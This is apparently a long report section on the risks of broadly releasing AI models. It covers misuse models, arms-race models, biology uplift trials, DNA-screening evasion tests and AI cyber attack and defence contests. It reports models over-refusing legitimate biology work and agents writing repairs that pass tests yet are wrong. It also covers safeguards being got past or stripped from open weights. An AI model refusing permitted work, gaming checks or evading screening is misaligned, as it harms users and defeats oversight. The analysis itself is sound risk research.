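A release also spreads knowledge. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps people prevent misuse more than it helps people commit it. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Their framework lists factors and has no equations. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the benefits of open science other than preventing misuse.

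An attacker gains little from a publication if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a release. A scientific insight helps capable groups that had narrowly missed it, while code helps people with less skill. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model themselves, so publishing them helps a small group with some expertise more than it helps a rich state.

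Defenders' success also depends on whether a solution exists, how many people will look for it, and how much it costs to spread. These conditions are favorable in software, where programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates carry it to users. They are unfavorable for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Conditions are worse still for uranium enrichment, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build better protection against nuclear weapons.

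Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI often resembled the harder cases because it can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. This fraud works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that a software patch can't change. Detectors might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them, and screening every call would be expensive and intrusive.

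Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the argument that publishing is justified because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Two master's students at Brown University had replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding it was futile. If every laboratory reasons this way, all of them publish, even if each would prefer that nobody did. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A test of marginal risk, which takes other people's releases as given, can lead to the opposite decision.

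They tentatively conclude that publication worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. This judgement is based on examples, mostly of AI that imitates people. Today's models also find flaws in software, the field where the framework most favours disclosure. So the framework can favour disclosure for some of a model's abilities and not for others, but a developer who publishes the weights releases them all at once.

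### When one developer can decide for everyone

Once several developers have equally capable models, any one of them can make that level of ability public. Suppose that a release would do more harm than good, and that each of n well-meaning developers has an independent probability p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, this chance is 41% with five developers and 88% with twenty.

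Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the "unilateralist's curse". In their model, nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic person decides. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner did, thinking a few "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

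The proposed remedy is for people to become more reluctant to act alone as the number who could act grows. They can share their evidence or defer to the group. They can also adjust privately, by asking what it would mean if they were the only person in favour. In one version of the model, the true values of initiatives and people's errors in estimating them both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If two people could act, each should do so only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

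*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. The objection has some merit, because the curse applies only to harmful initiatives. If most of what lone actors do against general opinion turns out well, deference will prevent more good than harm. But the possible harm from releasing open weights is unusually large and nobody can recall the release, so a good average record is less reassuring.

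The 41% figure also assumes that developers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same safety test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release will be closer to 10%.

The curse also works in reverse when everyone has a veto. If each of five states has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good rule, and the rule needs unanimous approval, it fails 41% of the time. Under majority voting, it fails only if at least three of the five are wrong, which happens less than 1% of the time. So broad participation in governance can make decisions much more reliable, provided that no participant can act or block alone.

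### More developers, less caution

The number of developers can also affect how careful each one is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

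If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. More teams make each one less careful because a team suffers the consequences of its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens one time in n. A small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by the same amount, however many rivals it has.

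Openness about progress increases the risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because a leader with a close rival can't be careful without losing its lead.

More teams can occasionally make the race safer. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5, and differences in capability matter much more than cutting corners (μ = 5). The chance of disaster then falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When μ is 1, adding teams has its usual effect and raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%.

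The n in this model counts developers who could finish first, so publishing methods raises it more than releasing a finished AI system does, and may also lower μ by making the teams more alike. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology and joining projects could reduce enmity, e. In their first scenario, with μ at 1, halving e is enough to make two teams choose complete safety. The model is very simple, with a single finish line and a disaster that only the winner can cause, whereas real developers release one system after another and can learn from failures.

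In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine a similar race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. They first model their opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

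They think these payoffs are wrong, because a race makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and the winner may not be able to dominate the losers. They argue that racing might be justified against a rival certain to race, but that a country can influence its rival's choice through agreements and perhaps deterrence. If so, giving more countries a say in the rules could slow the race, whereas giving more countries the means to win would speed it up.

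### If anyone could destroy a city

These models take the destructive power of a technology as given. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if that power became easy to obtain. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A few people would have used the method, and cities could not have survived. He regards it as luck that real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

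Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a small "apocalyptic residual" would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

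Deterrence doesn't work on people who accept their own destruction. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and estimates that halving their number would cut the risk they pose by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be, and in many cases a handful of users would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

He therefore concludes that general protection would require far stronger global governance and "extremely effective preventive policing". He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers intervene when it detects any. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He adds that it might have to be in place before the threat appeared, because a dangerous discovery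 could spread within days.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, discusses the drawbacks only briefly, and gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build such a system. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. For people who favour broad access because they fear concentrated power, these measures could therefore be as bad as the risks they are meant to prevent.

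He also describes narrower measures that wouldn't require watching everyone. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Hosted AI models and open weights differ in roughly the same way.

Critics doubt that the world is as vulnerable as Bostrom's thought experiment suggests. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want a global catastrophe, and questions whether technology must keep advancing. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) is sceptical that mass destruction is becoming easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. The small number of would-be destroyers is reassuring only if the technology remains difficult to use, because in Bostrom's scenario very few of them are enough to cause a catastrophe.

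Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects that someone will eventually find "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions for a catastrophe. But whether a recipe is ruinous can depend on what defences already exist. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to an immune one. For most dangers, then, broad access is safer after the defence arrives than before. Nielsen allows that some recipes may be so hard to defend against that only preventing their discovery would help.

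### Ten attackers or a thousand

To estimate how effective the defences would have to be, suppose that restricted access leaves ten attackers with a capable model, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none succeeds is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%.

Suppose broad access gives the same model to a thousand attackers. If nothing else changes, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^1000, which is over 99.99%. The defences that broad access makes possible must cut each attacker's chance from 1% to 0.01% to bring the overall chance back to about 9.5%. A hundredfold increase in attackers therefore requires roughly a hundredfold improvement in defence. A tenfold improvement would leave the overall chance at about 63%.

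The example assumes the newcomers are as dangerous as the original ten, which is probably too pessimistic. People who gain access only through a general release may lack equipment, patience or skill. If each of the 990 newcomers had a 0.01% chance while the original ten kept their 1%, the total would be 18%. Broad access would roughly double the risk, and defences would only have to halve everyone's chance to cancel the increase. For the total risk, how much AI helps a novice therefore matters as much as how many novices there are.

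The attackers may also succeed or fail together. Suppose they all use a method suggested by the same model, and the method has a 10% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each attacker has a 10% chance of success. Otherwise, nobody can succeed. Each attacker's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success is now 6.5% with ten attackers and only 10% with a thousand. If a single success is already the worst outcome, this correlation means that adding attackers raises the risk less. It is less reassuring if damage adds up, because a sound method would give a thousand attackers about a hundred successes at once.

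A defence that protects everyone at once can reduce total risk more than its average effect on each attacker suggests. If a thousand attackers each have a 1% chance of success, a vaccine or software update with a 90% chance of stopping every attack and a 10% chance of stopping none cuts each attacker's chance only tenfold, but it lowers the chance that at least one succeeds to about 10%. With a defence that stopped each attack independently with 90% reliability, that chance would be 63%. A shared defence must reach the poorest users and those slowest to adopt it, though, because attackers will look for anyone it has missed.

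Deterrence reduces the number of attackers rather than their chance of success. If fear of being caught stopped 99% of the thousand, ten would remain and the risk would be 9.6% again. If it stopped 90%, the risk would still be 63%. Deterrence works best on people who expect to be identified and want to survive, so it would probably stop more criminals than members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Open weights weaken deterrence somewhat, because a person who runs a model offline leaves no record with its developer.

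Deterrence between states has drawbacks of its own. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off when offence has an intermediate one, because they must then arm heavily to prevent wars, and the wars that still occur are large. A technology that shifts the balance slightly towards offence could therefore do more harm than its effect on the chance of any single attack suggests.

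A restricted model can also leak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it leaks to all thousand attackers before anyone has built defences. The total risk is then 90% of 9.6% plus 10% of nearly 100%, or about 19%, which is twice the risk under broad access with a hundredfold improvement in defence. But if broad access would improve defence only tenfold, restriction remains safer unless the chance of a leak is above about 59%. If a thief kept the model private, so that the leak added only ten attackers, the risk after the leak would be 18% rather than nearly 100%. Any defences built during the restriction would lower the risk after either kind of leak.

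### The conditions that decide the answer

The example comes down to one comparison. Broad access multiplies the number of attackers by some factor k and each attacker's chance of success by an uplift factor u. The defences it makes possible divide that chance by d. As long as the total risk is small, it changes by a factor of about k × u / d. Broad access therefore lowers the risk when d is greater than k × u, and raises it when d is smaller. Five conditions make an increase more likely:

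- One success is enough for a catastrophe. When damage simply adds up, a defence that stops 90% of attacks prevents about 90% of the harm. When any single success could kill millions, the same defence against a thousand attackers leaves the 63% chance calculated above.
- Defence is slower or dearer than attack. Attackers can use a model on the day of its release, but d hardly rises until people have built the defences, paid for them and put them in place.
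- Nobody can undo the release. An overestimate of d then has permanent effects, and the unilateralist's curse makes it likely that the most optimistic developer will act on one.
- Repair capacity is short. Better tools then reveal more flaws than defenders can fix, so u grows faster than d.
- Users can remove the safeguards. Safeguards reduce u for malicious users only as long as they hold.

The case for broad access is strongest when attackers already have equivalent tools and defenders do not. In that case k and u are both close to 1, so almost any improvement in defence is a gain. The case is also strong when harm is limited and society can recover and learn from the first attacks, or when a fix is cheap, quick and reaches everybody automatically. Developers can also accept more risk when they can withdraw access later.

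Broad access can also lower the risk if the people who control a restricted model are the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if several people have such a system, any of them could try to subjugate the rest. Suppose each holder of the strongest AI has a 5% chance of seizing power if nobody can resist. The risk rises from 5% with one holder to 23% with five who can't check one another. If the others can defeat nine attempts in ten, it falls to about 2.5%. Five holders are safer than one if mutual checks cut each attempt's chance of success by more than a factor of about five. This is much easier to achieve than the hundredfold improvement needed against a thousand attackers, which supports relying on a few rival holders rather than universal access to prevent a coup.

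## Trials and forecasts in biology

The effect of broad access to AI on biological attacks depends partly on how much AI raises one person's chance of success. Most researchers measure this in novices, people with little or no laboratory experience. Asking volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen would be unethical, so researchers have them work with harmless substitutes or answer questions on a computer. These two methods have given quite different results.

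### Novices in a real laboratory

From June to August 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks.

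The main measure was how many people grew the cells, assembled the DNA and produced the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. The researchers had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one.

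AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

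The participants used the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, but might have more than eight weeks and could ask other people for help.

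### Why computer tasks show a larger effect

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with many of the same models. The study, by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds typically did one longer computer task each, with or without AI.

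Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, closer to three and a half times. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts without it 22.2%. The comparison with experts may favor the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

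Someone whose test score triples can still be far from completing a project. A novice who gets 17% of answers right still gets most of them wrong, and one bad step can ruin laboratory work. The novice also has to carry out the advice by hand. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because technique is easier to learn by watching.

Novices also struggle to get good advice and to recognise bad advice. In the computer study, the models working alone usually did better than novices using them. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later found that bad advice had also hindered novices in the laboratory more than the trial's first analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main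 obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone to that rate. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 avoid several of the earlier models' mistakes, so the 2025 trial probably understates what novices could do now.

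*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, also disputes that a lack of practical skill protects the public. It argues that people can learn routine techniques within days or months, and that only skills such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure take years. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the 76 people without AI grew cells, a task the trial's designers had expected to be hard. But only five of the 76 completed all three central tasks, so skills that are easy to learn separately may still be hard to combine.

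Current models still make mistakes that novices would miss. In October 2026, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could plan complete DNA-assembly experiments. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the planning tasks and failed 14 of the 50 in all ten attempts. The failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew the experiment would have seen the errors.

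Computer tests don't always overstate what a model can do, however. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and all three assemblies worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. The researchers had shown the model its error messages until the instructions ran, whereas in simulation the model had not always done this checking itself.

### Newer models and more skilled users

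Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with new models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, published an account of the Active Site trial by one of the trial's designers. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The designer proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial revealed a danger, developers could then tighten the safeguards on their models.

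The proposal doesn't work for open weights, and METR acknowledges that it fails for any release that can't be reversed. Nearly eight months passed between the trial's first session and its publication, about as long as the capability lag of open-weight models. An open-weight model with the ability under study could therefore be available before the results were published.

Developers' own trials are faster, but they mostly assess plans and answers. Studies by RAND and OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 had the same limitation. They tested planning and information retrieval, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. In April 2026 Anthropic reported two biology trials of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one, people who wrote a virology protocol with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 11.6 for people with only the internet, according to *Section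 2*, a summary of the results. This is a large improvement, but the protocols written with AI still contained several serious errors on average.

People who already have some expertise may gain more. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. In tests of Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Anthropic found that the model sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, or presented guesses as facts. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others built on them. The company assumes that its strongest models could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but doesn't think the models can replace the rare specialists needed to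 make a new kind.

This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that publication most helps people who can use knowledge but could not have discovered it. It also means that trials of novices may miss the most dangerous users. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company blocked them (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). These cases don't show that anyone was planning an attack, but a developer could not have noticed or stopped the same work on a downloaded model.

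Monitoring by developers has not always been effective either. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. If a closed model already answers dangerous questions, publishing its weights adds less risk than it otherwise would.

### What forecasters expect

Laboratory trials can't measure the chance of an epidemic, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate it for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% if safeguards also protected the models and sellers of synthetic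 DNA had to screen their orders.

The experts therefore expected these measures to cancel most of the added risk. An open-weight model would lose much of that protection, so safety would depend more on screening. The abilities in the question are also less hypothetical now. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology troubleshooting test where individual experts average 0.22, though a top team would presumably beat that average.

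The institute later tested how well such people predict laboratory results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecasts were success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%. The "superforecasters", who have a record of good predictions but don't necessarily know any virology, were the most accurate.

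Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. It rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore only roughly doubled their original estimate. That is plausible, because an attacker must do more than complete laboratory tasks, and some outbreaks would be accidents that don't involve novices.

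*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Of 24 risks, weapons and cyberattacks ranked third in expected severity over five years, behind dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers. Even with practical countermeasures, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks, a risk that broad access may increase, a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They also put the centralisation of power, which broad access may reduce, above 10%.

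This 10% is much higher than the biology forecasts, since a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to only 1.5% over five years. But the questions differed, because the Delphi study included cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

None of these numbers is a measured frequency, as Saeri and colleagues say of their own. The middle half of the estimates from Parry's forecasters initially ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The virologists' errors also show that experts in a field can misjudge how novices will perform in it. Such surveys are more useful for learning which developments would change experts' minds, and which countermeasures they would choose, than for deciding whether the yearly risk is 0.2% or 0.7%.

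### Controlling materials instead of knowledge

Some people think society should worry less about the information people can get from AI models and more about the materials they can buy. Zuckerberg, for example, puts much of his trust in controls on dangerous materials. Someone with perfect instructions still needs supplies and equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening works regardless of which model the customer used, so it would be especially valuable if open models became capable of giving dangerous help.

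Screening currently has gaps. Gounder, a physician, criticises the American rules on both screening and risky research. AI could also help people get around screening. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that would pass screening and still assemble into a virus. The model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, though the company doubts that the test shows whether the designs would work. Controls on materials therefore reduce but don't eliminate the need to control knowledge.

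They also depend on who the attacker is. A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that states mostly have to be deterred. Broad access matters less for states, which can hire specialists and would probably get capable AI anyway.

Automated laboratories may make practical skill less of a barrier. Scientists in Shanghai have built one called AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built, stocked and occasionally repaired the laboratory, and that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* warns that such laboratories can't rely on staff to notice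 a suspicious experiment and need built-in safeguards. Their operators could also check every request, as the host of a closed model can.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from open models

Since users can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, developers could also try to keep an open-weight model from learning the most dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted efforts to restore the knowledge through further training on 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of text about biological threats.

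The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. The method therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find, and less well for knowledge that is public but hard to apply. These models were also very small by current standards, and a much stronger one might work out some of what its developer had removed. Anthropic considers a related approach called "modular training" promising, and has studied it with the company AE Studio. In principle, such methods confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can leave out of the public version.

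AI may also make it harder to withhold specialised tools, such as programs that design proteins. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited published information. If they can, keeping a tool private may add little security once its developer has published a detailed description of it.

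### How quickly defenders can respond

Covid-19 shows why faster science alone would not give defenders the advantage. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise any vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and many people in poor countries waited far longer for a dose. Giving more scientists AI that designs vaccines would speed up a step that was already fast. To shorten the rest, governments would need factories on standby, quicker trials and a way to deliver doses.

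Detection has a similar limit, because a new disease can spread for weeks before anyone recognises it, and AI can only analyse samples that someone has collected. Respirators and better ventilation don't depend on identifying the pathogen. They come closest to the general defence needed in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but people need to have them before an outbreak starts. In all these cases, broad access to AI helps much less than spending in advance.

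AI could still enable more people to design a defence. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with plant disease experts scored only slightly higher than the three without, and one of those three beat an expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and none had to carry out its plan on real crops. The result nevertheless suggests that a country with competent biologists but no specialists in a particular disease could use AI to make up for some of the missing expertise.

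Safeguards can hinder such work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed its public model, Fable 5, to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had been stopping too much legitimate science. The model still refused some work in virology and toxicology that researchers need for vaccines and antidotes. Anthropic therefore offers two versions of the same model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), one with strong biology safeguards for everyone and another for organisations that apply and pass a check. This gives vetted biologists more help than other users, but a scientist at an institution Anthropic doesn't recognise may be limited to the restricted version.

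## Tests of AI in cyber attack and defence

Researchers can test AI more directly in computer security than in biology, because breaking into a simulated network hurts nobody. They can also give attackers and defenders the same model and see which side gains more. The main experiments of this kind date from 2025 and used models far behind today's, so their exact scores are a poor guide to the current balance between attack and defence. They are still useful because they show how much the result depends on what counts as a successful defence.

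### The same model on both sides

The most direct comparison of AI attack and defence comes from *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), which staged 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each 15-minute match, each team had one agent defending a computer with built-in weaknesses and another attacking the other team's identical computer. All the agents ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

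Defenders fixed at least one weakness in 25 of 46 cases (54.3%), while attackers got in 13 times (28.3%). This difference is statistically significant, but fixing one weakness is a lenient measure of defence. Defenders fixed a weakness and kept every service running in 11 cases (23.9%), and in 7 (15.2%) they also kept intruders out. On these stricter measures, defenders did no better than attackers, but the sample is too small to show that the two sides were equal. On the strictest measure, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-percentage-point advantage for defence to a 30-percentage-point advantage for attack.

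Many defenders did damage by changing settings unrelated to the weakness, such as remote login settings. Of the 46 computers, 33 were not broken into, but usually not because of a clean defence, and the attackers might have broken into more with more time. The models cost about $4 per team per match, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Alias Robotics, one of the organisations behind the study, develops the agent software, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) used a similar format to match different models against each other, which is closer to a world where one side has better AI.

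*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real software instead of a game. It used 40 flaws from 25 systems, and companies or other organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. Agents had to find a flaw without being told about it, exploit one from a description, or repair one from a description. They had up to three attempts at each task. The table shows five of the eight agents.

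| Agent | Found a flaw | Exploited a described flaw | Repaired a described flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

The commercial coding products Codex CLI and Claude Code were much better at repair than at attack. Essentially the same models had no such advantage in the researchers' own simpler agents, probably because the commercial products include tools for editing code, which help with repairs more than with attacks. The offence-defence balance in this test depended on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. Attackers could presumably build tools better suited to attack.

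Safeguards may also have made AI look better at defence relative to attack, because models typically refuse attacks more often than repairs. Codex CLI refused 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini. Someone using an open-weight model could remove the safeguards that cause such refusals.

The study's cost figures appear to be totals for 40 tasks. If so, Claude Code and Codex CLI with o3-high cost $3 to $5 per task for finding a flaw, about $1 for exploiting one, and $1 to $2 for repairing one. At these prices, money would hardly limit attackers or defenders.

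### Repairs that only look right

However, automatic tests can accept a bad repair. The best evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models, or about $2,500 for each of the 53 projects. The 48 scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. A team earned up to 2 points for proving a flaw existed and up to 6 for repairing it.

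Team Atlanta won the contest with 392.8 points, while Trail of Bits scored 219.4. *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), attributes most of the gap to reliability. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled two of the leading systems. Small organisations that get a capable model would face similar engineering problems.

The analysis also tested two simpler agents on the same 63 flaws. Claude Code wrote 53 repairs that passed every automatic test, but experts found that 20 (38%) were wrong. For the other agent, 26 of 57 (46%) were wrong. Some repairs stopped a program from crashing without removing the underlying fault. One left the wrong colours at the edges of images, and another introduced a memory leak. Even the more accurate systems in the contest got 16% to 21% of their repairs wrong.

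Claude Code's attempts to repair all 63 flaws cost $119.53, or about $2 per flaw. Checking the results took a person-week of expert time, which costs far more. Because people still have to check the repairs, cheap AI may add less repair capacity than its price suggests.

This also casts doubt on the 90% repair rates in *BountyBench*, which counted a repair as successful if it stopped a known attack and the program still passed its tests. If 38% to 46% of those repairs were also wrong, the true rate would be about 49% to 56%, close to the rates for exploiting flaws. This is a rough guess because the programs and tests differed, but wrong repairs could account for most of the defenders' apparent lead.

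### What the contests leave out

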